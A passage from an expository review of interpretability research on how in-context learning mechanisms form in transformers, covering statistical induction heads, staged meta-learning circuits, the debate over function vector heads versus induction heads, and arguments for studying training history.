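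## Synthetic tasks in which in-context mechanisms form in stages

In the fading experiments, memorised labels displaced a working form of in-context learning. A stronger form of in-context learning can also displace a weaker one. In two synthetic tasks, transformers settle on one or two partial solutions before they learn the mechanism that solves the task. These partial solutions may help to build that mechanism, delay it, or simply be easier to learn.

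### Reading a Markov chain from its context

A Markov chain is a random sequence in which the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the current one. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, trained two-layer attention-only transformers on such sequences, usually with two or three different symbols and a length of 100. Each sequence came from a new chain with randomly drawn transition probabilities, so the model had to estimate them from the sequence itself instead of storing them in its weights.

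Suppose a chain with three symbols has produced "a b a b a c a b a". A model that ignores the sequence gives each symbol a 1/3 probability of coming next. A model that counts single symbols bases its prediction on five a's, three b's and one c. A model that counts pairs uses only the symbols that followed each earlier a, which were b three times and c once.

| Strategy | Probability of a | Probability of b | Probability of c |
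|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform guess | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Single-symbol counts | 5/9 | 3/9 | 1/9 |
| Pair counts | 0 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Pair counts with add-one smoothing | 1/7 | 4/7 | 2/7 |

The first two strategies give b the same probability, because b makes up exactly a third of the sequence, but they differ on a and c. Single-symbol counts make a the most likely next symbol, although a has never followed a.

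Raw pair counts are too confident. Four observations cannot rule out that a sometimes follows a, and a model that gives this a probability of zero has an infinite loss if it happens. When all transition probabilities are equally likely beforehand, the best estimate adds one to every count:

P(next is j | current is i) = (c_ij + 1) / (N_i + k)

Here c_ij is the number of times j has followed i, N_i is the number of times anything has followed i, and k is the number of symbols. For b after a, this gives (3 + 1) / (4 + 3) = 4/7.

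### From single counts to pair counts

Edelman and colleagues compared the models' predictions with the three strategies throughout training. The predictions started out uniform and soon came close to those based on single-symbol counts. The loss then hardly improved for a long time, until it dropped abruptly and the predictions switched to pair counts. Models trained from ten random seeds all went through the same stages, at somewhat different times. One-layer transformers, with or without MLPs, stayed at single-symbol counts even with eight times as much training.

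The attention patterns show that the final strategy uses the ordinary induction circuit. In the example, the second layer attends equally to the symbols that followed the earlier a's (b, b, c and b), so the average of what it copies is three quarters b and one quarter c. Edelman and colleagues call this a statistical induction head. When the earlier matches have different continuations, its output reflects how often each one occurred.

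The models go through more stages when the next symbol depends on more of the symbols before it. When it depended on the last two, transformers with three heads per layer first guessed uniformly, then used counts of single symbols, then of pairs, and finally of triples. Models with one head per layer never progressed past counts of pairs.

Varre, Yüce and Flammarion (2025), in *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers*, explain why training pauses at these strategies. Suppose that b follows a 90 percent of the time when x came before the a, and 10 percent when y did, and that both cases are equally common. A model that looks only at a gives b a probability of 50 percent, which is 40 points too low in the first case and 40 points too high in the second. Any small adjustment that depends only on a helps in one case as much as it hurts in the other, so the average slope of the loss is zero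 for such adjustments. In the solutions they constructed, the heads that could look further back are switched off, and small changes to those heads have no effect either.

The proof applies to a simplified two-layer transformer, in the limit of very long sequences and very large weights. When a model of this kind with two first-layer heads was trained, both heads first attended to the previous symbol, and the model counted pairs. One head then shifted its attention to the symbol two places back, which allowed the model to count triples. The pair-counting circuit kept one of its heads and gained a new input, so in this case the earlier stage looks like part of the later one.

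### Does the simpler solution delay the better one?

The plateau at single-symbol counts could be an obstacle, or training could need that long to build the induction circuit. To find out, Edelman and colleagues varied how useful single counts were in chains of two symbols, x and y. If x is equally likely to follow either symbol, the current symbol is irrelevant and single counts are the best strategy. If x is as likely to follow x as y is to follow y, both symbols are equally common in the long run and single counts are useless. They trained models on distributions close to these two extremes and on mixtures of the two, then tested all the models on the original chains.

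Models learned much faster, without a long plateau, when single counts were useless. The team suggests that the simpler solution may delay the better one.

The experiment also made the current symbol more informative as single counts became less useful. The chance that x comes next differs between the two current symbols by about 0.1 on average where single counts are most useful, and by about 0.5 where they are least useful. Some of the faster learning could therefore come from pairs being more useful for prediction. A cleaner test would keep the data the same and prevent the model from using single counts.

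The team's theory provides separate support. It reduces the transformer to two sets of weights, one for which symbols match and one for how far back to look. After the first update, the weight for matching a symbol with itself has grown about four times as much as the weight for matching it with the other symbol, so the second layer is already moving towards the right solution. But the first layer gives the most weight to the current position, which leads towards single counts. Looking one symbol back gets the largest weight only on the second update, because that signal depends on the second layer having begun to match symbols. When single counts are useless, the first layer does not favour the current position.

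This calculation also predicts that the first layer should develop a preference for looking back any odd number of symbols, although only the previous one is useful. For chains in which both symbols have the same probability, r, of repeating, the signal for looking back m symbols is proportional to the average of λ^(m+1), where λ = 2r − 1. If λ is spread evenly between −1 and 1, this average is 1/3 for one symbol back, 0 for two, 1/5 for three and 0 for four. Edelman and colleagues found this preference for odd distances in real transformers shortly before the second drop in loss. But the reduced model spent little or no time relying on single-symbol counts, so it explains the order of learning better than the length of the plateau.

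### Help from a path that later disappears

Gibson and colleagues trained transformers on a fixed set of K chains and found that the single-count stage can also help. For very large K, they derived a simplified model whose prediction is a weighted mixture of four paths through the network. At the plateau, three of these paths, all of which count single symbols, each contribute a third of the prediction. The finished circuit uses only one of them, in which the second layer reads directly from the sequence.

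One of the discarded paths, which takes the first layer's average straight to the prediction, initially leads that layer to attend to the previous symbol. With ten symbols, the symbol before the current one is about 8 percent more likely than chance to come next, because some chains tend to repeat a symbol several times. Attending to it therefore gives this path slightly better predictions, and the induction head needs the same attention pattern.

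The team tested this by replacing the second-to-last symbol of each sequence with a random draw, which removes the short-range hint. Attention to the previous symbol then grew with the square of training time instead of linearly. Part of the early solution therefore helps the later one form, even if the early solution's ability to predict also reduces the gain from replacing it.

A sharp drop still follows this slow start, since the attention weights respond steeply once both layers are partly in place. In the simplified model, the wait before the drop grows roughly as N / log N when the model predicts only the last symbol of a sequence of length N, and as about 2N / (log N)² when it predicts every symbol. In the second case, increasing N from 256 to 1,024 would lengthen the wait by a factor of about 2.6, much less than the factor of 16 in Muşat and colleagues' task. A longer sequence in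 their task contains more pairs but still only one useful match, whereas a longer Markov sequence contains more examples of every transition. Gibson and colleagues confirmed the first formula in transformers trained with a simple optimiser, but results with more sophisticated optimisers and position encodings deviate from the theory.

The single-count stage does not always lead to an induction head, since models trained on too few chains memorise them instead. The team put this first threshold for K at about 94. In 64 runs close to it, the induction head either formed early or did not form within 50,000 iterations. To test whether the threshold depends on how fast models learn the induction head relative to memorising, the team changed the speed of each process. Slowing the learning of attention to the previous symbol roughly doubled the threshold. Telling the model which chain it was seeing,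 which speeds up memorising, raised it about tenfold.

*Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (2024) reports that training time and context length, along with the number of chains, determine which of several strategies a transformer's predictions resemble. A stage therefore describes a model's behaviour on inputs of a certain length, and the same checkpoint may seem to be at different stages on short and long sequences.

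### Inferring a task from examples

*Beyond Induction Heads* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) introduces in-context meta-learning, a few-shot task that copying cannot solve. The setup has 64 classes of items, 32 labels and three tasks. Each task randomly assigns a label to every class, and these assignments stay the same throughout training. For example, class 7 might have label 4 in the first task, 19 in the second and 30 in the third.

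A prompt shows four labeled items from the same task, followed by a query item. None of the four belongs to the query's class, so the model must infer the task from the examples and then recall the query's label under that task. This combines in-context and in-weights learning, because the weights must store up to 192 class-label pairs and the prompt only shows which ones to use.

The model had two attention-only layers with one head each, followed by an MLP that predicted the label. Its accuracy rose in three jumps separated by plateaus.

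| Phase | Accuracy | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: no context | 30–40% | Query attends to itself | Query attends to itself |
| 2: labels only | About 75% | Query attends to the example labels | Query attends to itself |
| 3: full context | 100% | Each label attends to its item | Query attends to the example labels |

In the first phase, the model chooses among the labels the query can have without identifying which task applies, so it is right about a third of the time. In the third phase, the first layer joins each item to its label, much as a previous-token head does in an induction circuit. The second layer then collects these pairs, from which the model can identify the task.

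The second phase is less obvious, since the model ignores which item each label belongs to. Minegishi and colleagues explain it with a simpler version, with two tasks and a different label for every class. Suppose that the query has label 4 in one task and 19 in the other, and that 19 appears among the examples. Another class already has that label in the current task, so the answer must be 4. With K classes and four examples, the telltale label appears with probability 4/(K − 1). If it does not, the model has to guess between two labels, so its expected accuracy is

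½ + 2/(K − 1)

This is 79 percent for 8 classes, 63 percent for 16 and 56 percent for 32. Models restricted to the labels-only circuit matched these values almost exactly.

The argument does not apply directly to the main experiment, where two classes can share a label. The labels there may reveal the task in another way, because random assignment makes some labels more common in one task than in another.

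Shuffling the labels among the examples should not affect a model that ignores which label goes with which item. When the researchers shuffled the labels, accuracy rose at about the time of the second phase, as it did on ordinary prompts. They suggest that a similar circuit could explain why large language models sometimes do almost as well with random labels in the examples. The comparison is loose, however, because the shuffled labels in this experiment still came from the correct task.

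### How the team identified the circuits

Minegishi and colleagues inspected the attention patterns at each plateau, then tracked three quantities throughout training: the query's attention to itself, its total attention to the example labels, and the average attention from each label to its item. These changed at the same steps as the accuracy, but this is only a correlation.

For stronger evidence, the team trained new networks, each with only the attention patterns of one phase. Each network stopped improving at the accuracy of its phase. The network with the third phase's patterns reached 100 percent in a single jump, without going through the earlier phases. Each phase's patterns are therefore enough to produce its accuracy, and the last circuit does not need the first two.

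The restricted network had a large advantage, though, because it didn't have to find the right attention pattern among the alternatives, so its quick success does not show that the earlier circuits delay the last one in an unrestricted network. They might even help, for instance if the MLP learns from them which labels each class can have, since the final circuit also needs that information.

Changes to the data also removed some of the phases:

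- With 32 classes, the model skipped the first phase. With 128 or 256, it skipped the second, probably because the labels alone gave away too little to produce a visible plateau.
- More variation within each class removed the second phase and eventually the first as well, since storing labels in the weights became harder.
- With 16 or more examples in the prompt, the model went to full accuracy in one phase.
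- With a single task whose prompts always contained the answer, an ordinary induction circuit formed in one phase.

These runs suggest that neither partial solution is a necessary step. They are weaker evidence about delay, because each change to the data also made some of the circuits easier or harder to learn.

### Building blocks, obstacles and early arrivals

No single account of how earlier stages affect later ones fits both tasks. In the Markov task, the single-count stage's predictions seem to slow the formation of the induction head, while one of that stage's paths helps to start it. In the meta-learning task, the final circuit can form without the earlier ones, but it is still unclear whether they speed up or slow down its formation. The table shows which interventions are relevant to each interpretation.

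| Task and study | Intervention | Result | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markov chains, Edelman and colleagues | Make single counts useless | Faster learning, no long plateau | Obstacle, though pairs also became more informative |
| Markov chains, Gibson and colleagues | Remove the hint that one early path uses | Slower growth of attention to the previous symbol | Building block |
| Markov chains, Gibson and colleagues | Change the speed of one competing circuit | A different circuit can follow single counts | Earlier stage that does not determine the next |
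| Meta-learning, Minegishi and colleagues | Allow only the final circuit's attention patterns | Full accuracy in one jump | Earlier circuits are unnecessary |
| Meta-learning, Minegishi and colleagues | Change the classes, variation or examples | One or both partial solutions disappear | Earlier circuits are unnecessary |

An early circuit can both help and hinder the formation of a later one because its parts have different effects. Its attention pattern may be a useful starting point, while its predictions remove much of the error that would otherwise drive further learning. An experiment that removes the whole stage measures only the net effect. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to keep the attention pattern and block its contribution to the prediction, or the reverse.

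When there are several transitions, an explanation of a circuit's origin also has to start from the strategy the model already uses. In the staged tasks, that strategy determines how much a new circuit can still improve predictions. It plays little role in the product-of-factors account of a single abrupt transition, which attributes the delay to the growth of interdependent parts. The statistical induction head forms because pair counts predict better than single counts, so comparing pair counts with uniform guesses would overstate the pressure to form it. In the meta-learning task, the same final circuit can form after two, one or no partial solutions, so the finished circuit does not show which route training took.

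### Which transitions an averaged loss curve shows

Whether a transition is visible in the loss curve depends on how much it improves the average prediction, how many examples it affects, and whether other circuits are improving at the same time. In the Markov task, both drops stand out with two or three different symbols. With more, the long-run frequencies become more equal, and predicting from single-symbol counts improves less on uniform guessing. Edelman and colleagues then had to lengthen the sequences from 100 to 200 symbols to make the single-count stage visible. The plateau and the later drop appeared at both lengths, so with the shorter sequences, the loss curve alone could have shown only one of the two transitions.

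The labels-only phase can go unnoticed for a similar reason. In the simplified meta-learning task, it raises accuracy by 29 percentage points with 8 classes but by less than one point with 256. Such a small change would be hard to see in an average over many other predictions.

Averaging over tasks can hide even large transitions. When Minegishi and colleagues made one task much more common than the others, the model first memorised that task's labels, while on the rarer tasks it went straight to the full-context circuit. Accuracy on each task changed considerably, but average accuracy across tasks followed nearly the same course as before.

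Accuracy also rose without clear plateaus in a model with two heads per layer, because one head kept attending to the query while the other developed the full-context pattern. The second head still went through a labels-only pattern at around step 30,000. The team also found that in GPT2-XL, a fully trained language model, labels attend to their examples mostly in early layers and the query attends to labels mostly in later ones. This resembles the final circuit, but a fully trained model cannot show whether the earlier phases occurred.

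Training checkpoints give some evidence that in-context mechanisms also form in stages in language models. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) tested OLMo-2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights on two kinds of prompt, one with two labels used twice each and the other with four labels used once each. Both models copied repeated labels at the first checkpoint, after 21 billion tokens in the smaller model and 42 billion in the larger. The smaller model later mostly stopped giving a label when none was repeated. It still gave one in at least 60 percent of such prompts up to 315 billion tokens, but in at most 17 percent from 839 billion on. By 630 billion tokens, the larger model could choose the label for the query's class with 67 percent accuracy, which the smaller model never learned to do.

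The paper describes the order of copying, holding back and choosing by class as the one that the dependencies between the parts require, but the evidence for this is limited. The larger model already held back in most cases at its first checkpoint, so its record cannot show whether copying came first. At the smaller model's first checkpoint, switching off 16 heads that attend to repeated tokens removed the preference for the repeated label. This shows that copying depends on those heads, but not that the later abilities depend on copying. Testing that would require preventing copying from forming during training and seeing whether the other two abilities still appear.

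## Few-shot prompting and the heads that begin as induction heads

In Minegishi and colleagues' meta-learning task, the model used the examples to work out which task applied, then recalled the answer from its weights. Few-shot prompts often require the same of a language model, for example when they pair words with their opposites and end with a new word. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found a small group of heads whose output represents the task. Researchers have since disagreed about whether few-shot learning depends mainly on these heads rather than on induction heads, and whether some of them start out as induction heads.

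### Finding function vector heads

Take the prompt "hot: cold, tall: short, early:". A capable model continues with "late". If the answers are in the wrong places, as in "hot: short, tall: cold, early:", the examples no longer show a consistent relationship, and "late" becomes less likely. Todd and colleagues used this contrast to score every attention head:

1. Run the model on many correct prompts for the task, each with different words, and average the head's output at the final token. The particular words mostly cancel out, and what the prompts have in common remains.
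2. Run the model on a shuffled prompt and record the probability of the right answer.
3. Run the shuffled prompt again, but put the average from step 1 in place of the head's own output.
4. Subtract the first probability from the second.

The score of head a is therefore

score(a) = P(answer | shuffled prompt, average output for a) − P(answer | shuffled prompt)

A head that raises the probability of "late" from 0.10 to 0.16 would score 0.06 on that prompt. Todd and colleagues averaged each head's scores over many prompts and tasks. In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, they kept the 10 highest-scoring of the 448 heads. A task's function vector is the sum of these heads' average outputs on that task.

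To test the vector, the team added it to the residual stream at the final token, about a third of the way through the layers. They used six tasks, including antonyms, capital cities and English-to-French translation, and only queries that the model got right when given ten correct examples. On shuffled prompts, the vector raised GPT-J's accuracy from 39.1 to 90.8 percent. With no examples, accuracy rose from 5.5 to 57.5 percent in GPT-J and from 8.2 to 83.8 percent in the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 2. The antonym vector also worked in ordinary sentences. After 'The word "x", means', GPT-J gave the opposite of the word 55.2 percent of the time, up from 1.5 percent.

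The vector has much less effect in late layers, which suggests that it triggers a computation in the layers that follow. The vector often favours the kind of word the task calls for, but one rebuilt from that information alone doesn't work as well.

*Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) found that function vectors did not make Google's Gemma 3 models perform a task without examples.

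Function vector heads are easy to confuse with induction heads because they mostly attend from the final token to the answers in the examples. An induction head would do the same, because the final token is a colon and an answer followed each earlier colon. Todd and colleagues noticed the resemblance, but some of their function vector heads did not show the induction pattern on other repeated text.

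### Switching off one kind of head and keeping the other

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt separated induction heads from function vector heads by giving every head in 12 models a score for each kind. The models were seven from Pythia, four versions of GPT-2 and one of Llama 2, with between 70 million and 7 billion weights. The induction score was a version of the prefix-matching score, and the function vector score followed Todd and colleagues' method. In most of the analysis, they used the top 2 percent of heads on each score to represent that kind.

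The two groups, induction heads and function vector heads, did not overlap in seven models and shared 5 to 15 percent of their heads in the other five. Four of the models have fewer than 150 heads, so their groups contain only one to three heads each, and an overlap of zero is unsurprising. If the two scores were unrelated, the groups would share about 2 percent of their heads, so even 5 percent is more than expected by chance. The scores are correlated, since the typical function vector head was at about the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the typical induction head ranked similarly for function vectors.

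Yin and Steinhardt then switched off between 1 and 20 percent of each model's heads, replacing each head's output with its average over the few-shot prompts. They measured accuracy on 19 tasks that they had not used to score the heads, with ten examples per prompt. Removing function vector heads lowered accuracy the most, but removing induction heads also lowered it more than removing random heads did.

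Because of the correlation, some of the damage from removing induction heads could come from heads that do both jobs. The researchers therefore repeated the test, sparing the top 2 percent of function vector heads when they removed induction heads, and the top 2 percent of induction heads when they removed function vector heads. In models with more than a billion weights, removing the remaining induction heads hurt accuracy only about as much as removing random heads, while removing the remaining function vector heads still lowered it substantially. The difference grew with model size, and in the smallest model, with 70 million weights, the two kinds mattered about equally.

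The in-context learning score, by contrast, depended more on induction heads than on function vector heads in models with more than 345 million weights, though the gap shrank as models grew. In the smallest models, removing either kind had no more effect than removing random heads. Few-shot accuracy and the in-context learning score therefore measure different abilities, and Yin and Steinhardt consider this the main reason their conclusion differs from the 2022 claim that induction heads explain most in-context learning.

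The comparison of few-shot accuracy favours function vector heads in one respect. The function vector score measures how much a head helps with few-shot prompts, so high-scoring heads are likely to matter for such prompts, while the induction score only measures where a head attends on random tokens. Scoring and testing on separate tasks prevents the selection from depending on particular tasks, but it doesn't remove this advantage.

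The exclusions also limit what the results can show. A large model can lose most of its pure induction heads and still learn from examples, but the results don't establish what the heads that score highly on both measures contribute, or which of their two behaviours makes them useful.

### Pattern tasks that depend on induction heads

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, had reached the opposite conclusion. In Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B, they switched off the 1 or 3 percent of heads with the highest prefix-matching scores, which is about 10 or 31 heads in Llama-3-8B. As a control, they switched off the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers.

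The main tasks use arbitrary labels. In the repetition task, a sequence such as "X H X H" is labeled "Foo", and a random sequence such as "Z E W F" is labeled "Bar". In a word-pair task, a fruit followed by an animal is "Foo", and a piece of furniture followed by a profession is "Bar". Without examples, the models are right about half the time. The table gives their percentage accuracy with ten examples.

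| Model and task | Intact | 1% induction heads off | 1% random heads off | 3% induction heads off | 3% random heads off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, repetition | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, word pairs | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 |
| InternLM2-20B, repetition | 88.1 | 73.4 | 86.9 | 72.5 | 84.1 |
| InternLM2-20B, word pairs | 95.6 | 90.0 | 94.6 | 89.1 | 96.3 |

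Removing 31 heads lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy on the repetition task from 91 percent to chance. The models also gained less from examples on ordinary language tasks. When the task was to judge whether a sentence is subjective, removing 1 percent of induction heads cut Llama's gain from ten examples by 63.8 percent, compared with 11.8 percent for random heads.

Crosbie and Shutova then left the heads in place but blocked part of their attention. In the letter tasks, they stopped each colon, label and line break from attending to whatever had followed earlier tokens of the same kind. In Llama, blocking this pattern in 3 percent of heads lowered accuracy on the repetition task to 58.7 percent, and in InternLM2 it did more damage than removing the heads. These heads therefore contribute mainly through the induction pattern. But the experiment can't separate induction from function vectors,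 because it also blocks attention from the final colon to the earlier labels, which function vector heads use too.

### Why the two studies disagree

The metric can't explain this disagreement, since both studies measured few-shot accuracy. Model size doesn't explain it either, because Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads matter less in larger models, and Crosbie and Shutova's models are larger than any of theirs.

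The overlap between induction heads and function vector heads probably explains part of the disagreement. Crosbie and Shutova did not check whether the heads they removed also had high function vector scores. Yin and Steinhardt's first ablations, which also did not exclude overlapping heads, likewise showed that removing induction heads hurts performance more than removing random ones. The results agree this far, and the dispute is about which behaviour of the removed heads mattered.

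The tasks also differ. When the only possible answers are "Foo" and "Bar", the right answer is usually somewhere in the prompt, so attending to similar examples and copying their label is a good strategy. Many of the tasks from Todd and colleagues ask for a word that the examples don't contain. Results from the altered model that Şahin and colleagues trained with little reward for copying suggest that this difference matters. It did about as well as the ordinary model on tasks that need stored knowledge, but much worse on most tasks whose answer is in the prompt. When asked to pick the first of five listed words, the ordinary model was right 95.6 percent of the time and the altered model 17.1 percent.

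Copying can contribute a lot even to an ordinary language task like sentiment classification. In Şahin and colleagues' tests, the ordinary model scored 64.6 percent when the examples included the right label. Without that label it scored 2.7 percent, probably because it copied the wrong one, while the altered model's score rose from 17.4 to 36.8 percent. Crosbie and Shutova found one of their largest effects on a sentiment task, where removing 1 percent of induction heads eliminated Llama's gain from the examples.

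The ablation method may account for some of the rest. Both studies replaced a head's output with an average, but Yin and Steinhardt averaged over few-shot prompts, while Crosbie and Shutova averaged over ordinary English text. An average over few-shot prompts may preserve information that all such prompts share, such as the fact that an answer comes next, and an average over prose would remove it. This is unlikely to be the main cause, since Yin and Steinhardt found the same pattern when they set the outputs to zero or replaced them with those of another head.

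Running the "Foo" and "Bar" tasks with Yin and Steinhardt's exclusions would show how much of the disagreement comes from overlapping heads and how much from the tasks. Until someone does this, the evidence supports the view that function vector heads matter more when the examples identify a task and the answer comes from the weights, while induction heads, or heads that behave like them, matter more when the answer is a label in the prompt.

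### A partial test in 2026

*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) repeats part of the comparison in models that reuse the same computations at several depths. A depth-grown model starts training with a few layers and periodically duplicates a block of them, after which the copies train separately. A looped model applies the same block of layers several times. The paper compares both with an ordinary model of the same depth, with up to 3 billion weights. The three largest models trained on the same 100 billion tokens in the same order.

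In the grown and looped models, switching off the heads with the highest induction scores reduced few-shot performance and raised the loss on late tokens more than it did in the ordinary model. Function vector heads remained important. The relative importance of the two kinds of head therefore depends on how a model gets its depth, as well as on its size.

In the grown model, most of the strong induction heads at the end of training descended from heads that already did induction early in training, when the model was shallow. Duplicating layers had copied these early heads to new depths. This helps explain why the grown model depends more on induction heads, but we can't infer much from it about ordinary models, which have no such copies.

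### From induction head to function vector head

Yin and Steinhardt also measured both scores at eight checkpoints in each of the seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at about step 1,000 of 143,000, after about 2 billion tokens, and their scores rose sharply before levelling off or declining slightly. Function vector heads appeared at about step 16,000, after about 34 billion tokens, and their scores rose gradually through the end of training.

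Many of the heads that had high function vector scores at the end of training had high induction scores earlier, some as high as those of the heads that stayed induction heads. Their induction scores then fell as their function vector scores rose. The researchers found no head that made the opposite change. The heads that were induction heads at the end of training had low function vector scores at every checkpoint.

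The timing makes the asymmetry somewhat less surprising. Induction heads form first, so any early switch between the two roles can only go from induction to function vector. Still, almost 90 percent of training remained after the function vector heads appeared, which left plenty of time for heads to switch the other way. Induction scores can also fall without this transition, since Xu saw early induction heads become attention sinks or duplicate-token heads. The rise in function vector scores among so many former induction heads still needs explaining.

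### Three readings of the transition

Yin and Steinhardt favour the view that induction is a stepping stone to the function vector mechanism. In their account, a head first learns induction, which is simpler and gives the model some ability to learn from examples, and then develops the more effective mechanism. This fits the order in which the two appear and the tendency of function vector heads to be in slightly deeper layers. Few-shot accuracy also began to rise when the induction heads appeared, long before the function vector scores did. But some of that early rise may come from copying labels. In two of Şahin and colleagues' additional training runs, accuracy on prompts whose examples did not include the right answer stayed below 3 percent until step 3,000.

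Some function vector heads never had high induction scores, as Yin and Steinhardt acknowledge. A function vector head therefore doesn't have to start as an induction head, although a model might still need induction heads before it can develop function vector heads.

Another possibility is that both kinds of head depend on something that forms early, and information about the previous token is a good candidate. An induction head needs it to find the right position, and a head that infers a task needs each answer linked to its question. When Şahin and colleagues switched off the two strongest previous-token heads in their trained ordinary model, few-shot accuracy fell almost to zero.

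They also took the output of an early layer containing previous-token heads in a partly trained model and copied it into an untrained one. The highest prefix-matching score in the untrained model's later layers rose from 0.076 to 0.122, and the heads that responded most were among those with the highest scores at the end of ordinary training. Some heads may therefore be predisposed at initialisation to show the induction pattern once they receive previous-token information. If so, an early induction score could be a side effect of reading that information, and those heads could later specialise in different ways. However, the increase is small, and the experiment did not track function vector heads.

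Yin and Steinhardt consider the related idea that function vector heads combine induction with some other mechanism, and that a head's induction score falls as its attention becomes more varied. They object that removing function vector heads outside the top 2 percent for induction still hurts few-shot accuracy. This objection is weaker than it looks, because a head outside the top 2 percent, such as one at the 95th percentile, could still do some induction.

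The third reading is that the scores overlap because of how they are defined. The prompts used for the function vector score repeat the same format, so an induction head will attend to the answers in the examples. Its average output over correct prompts will then favour typical answers for that task. Putting this output into a shuffled prompt could raise the probability of the right answer even if the head represents nothing more abstract than those answers, especially when a task has few possible answers. Crosbie and Shutova observed this attention pattern in Llama-3-8B, where the strongest induction head attended from the final colon mainly to the labels, particularly the correct one.

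This would explain why induction heads have fairly high function vector scores. It doesn't explain why one score falls while the other rises in the same head, since a shared measurement would tend to move both together. So the overlap probably inflates the correlation in finished models, while the change during training reflects a real change in what the heads do.

### What a training experiment would have to show

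Yin and Steinhardt suggest removing induction heads during training to see how function vector heads develop. The table shows what each interpretation predicts for that experiment and for another that blocks previous-token heads.

| Reading | Induction heads can't form | Previous-token heads can't form |
|---|---|---|
| Stepping stone | Function vector heads form late, weakly or not at all | The same, because induction heads need previous-token heads |
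| Shared ingredient | Function vector heads form normally | Neither kind forms normally |
| Overlapping scores | Function vector heads form, but without high induction scores early on | Function vector heads can still form |

An informative experiment would have to block induction without much other damage, compare the result with the effect of an equally large change elsewhere, and follow individual heads through training. It would also have to continue well past the point where function vector heads normally appear.

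Induction is hard to block. Şahin and colleagues first added a penalty for the induction attention pattern to the training loss. The pattern weakened, but the model learned to read the same information from a neighbouring position and kept copying. They then reset the weights of any head whose prefix-matching score rose above 0.3. In a model with 160 million weights, this produced about three times as many high-scoring heads as an ordinary run. When they also reset the optimiser's stored values for those heads, training got stuck. The model learns to copy in some way as long as copying lowers the loss, so the team instead removed that benefit.

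That experiment is the closest anyone has come to running the test. Although the altered model had few strong induction heads, function vector heads still developed, and few-shot learning depended on them more than on the heads with the highest prefix-matching scores. In a pair of models with 2.8 billion weights, the altered one scored higher than the ordinary one on 34 tasks (25.2 against 23.0 percent), and the gap was wider when the right answer was not among the examples (30.3 against 18.4 percent). Function vector heads therefore don't require the usual phase change or a large set of strong induction heads, which counts against the strongest version of the stepping-stone reading.

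The altered model also depended less on any one previous-token head, and its few-shot accuracy fell gradually as the team switched off more of these heads. This is consistent with a shared ingredient, but the evidence comes from a finished model and doesn't show what the function vector heads needed while they were forming.

The results don't rule out a weaker version of the stepping-stone reading. The altered model still had heads that attended in the induction pattern, though many of them did not copy, and such attention might be enough to start a function vector head. The team reported function vector scores only for finished models, so the results don't show whether individual heads first went through an induction stage. Training also stopped at step 19,900, soon after function vector heads appear in Pythia models according to Yin and Steinhardt, so the experiment could have missed later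 differences.

A stricter version of the training method gave a less clear result. It also excluded tokens that completed a pair similar but not identical to an earlier one, which left 52.5 percent of all tokens out of the loss. Copying fell further, and few-shot accuracy without the right answer in the examples was 12.8 percent, below the ordinary model's 15.1. The lower accuracy could be due to less copying or to losing about half the training signal. The team reported no control for the stricter version. Their control for the milder version left out the same number of tokens at random, but it ran for only 5,000 steps.

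## Does the history of a mechanism explain it?

If an experiment showed that a particular function vector head began as an induction head, it isn't obvious that researchers would know more about what the head does now. Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models change during training, has argued that a model's past is often the key to understanding the finished model. In her essay *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023), she uses the title phrase for methods that examine only the finished model.

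### Leftovers that look useful

Saphra's opening example is the cuckoo. For centuries, Europeans thought it an honour for a nesting bird to receive a cuckoo's egg, and believed that the bird fed the chick out of hospitality. Once biologists considered how the cuckoo's behaviour evolved, the same scene looked like exploitation. Her argument about neural networks runs as follows:

1. People readily invent a purpose for any regular pattern they find. If an attention head links verbs to their objects, it seems to be there for the sake of grammar.
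2. Training can leave a pattern in a model for other reasons. A pattern may be vestigial, like the human tailbone, which means that it once had a use and lost it. It may also be a side effect that never had one.
3. Such leftovers are plausible because models work differently early and late in training. Early language models behave much like tables of short word sequences.
4. Tests on the finished model can't reliably identify leftovers. Observation shows only that the pattern exists. Switching it off puts the rest of the model in a state it never met in training, so performance may fall even if the pattern was not part of the model's strategy.
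5. Researchers should therefore also study how the pattern developed.

Saphra's own work on text classifiers illustrates the last step. Her team trained the same classifier many times from different random seeds, and the results fell into groups that generalised differently. The team suspected that each group was stuck in its own region of the loss surface. But one group could have been an earlier stage of the other, in which case its members would have moved across with more training. The final models alone could not have settled this. Checkpoints showed that models at the centre of a group became more firmly attached to it over time, although some did switch to the better group.

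In Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), Saphra uses image classifiers as an example of a mechanism left over from training. Some of their neurons respond strongly to only one class, such as cats, and appear essential for recognising it. Yet networks performed better when researchers prevented such neurons from developing. According to *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a position paper Saphra co-wrote, later work explained this by showing that the neurons are a vestige of early training.

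The first of these results shows only that a network can do well without selective neurons. A network trained in the usual way might still depend on the ones it has, and perform worse as a result.

The evidence also came from changing the training, not just observing it. Saphra accepts that causal claims require interventions, and that some functions are clear without any history, such as the heart's function of pumping blood. In practice, she proposes only that researchers who analyse a finished model repeat the analysis on several earlier checkpoints.

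### Syntactic attention in a masked language model

Saphra also co-wrote *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Angelica Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023), an experiment on a pattern that she treats with suspicion in her essay. The paper studies BERT, a masked language model, which fills in hidden tokens using the text on both sides instead of predicting the next token. Some of BERT's heads attend from a word to words grammatically linked to it. When the model predicts "nests" in a sentence about a bird that builds ugly nests, one head may attend to "ugly" and another to "builds".

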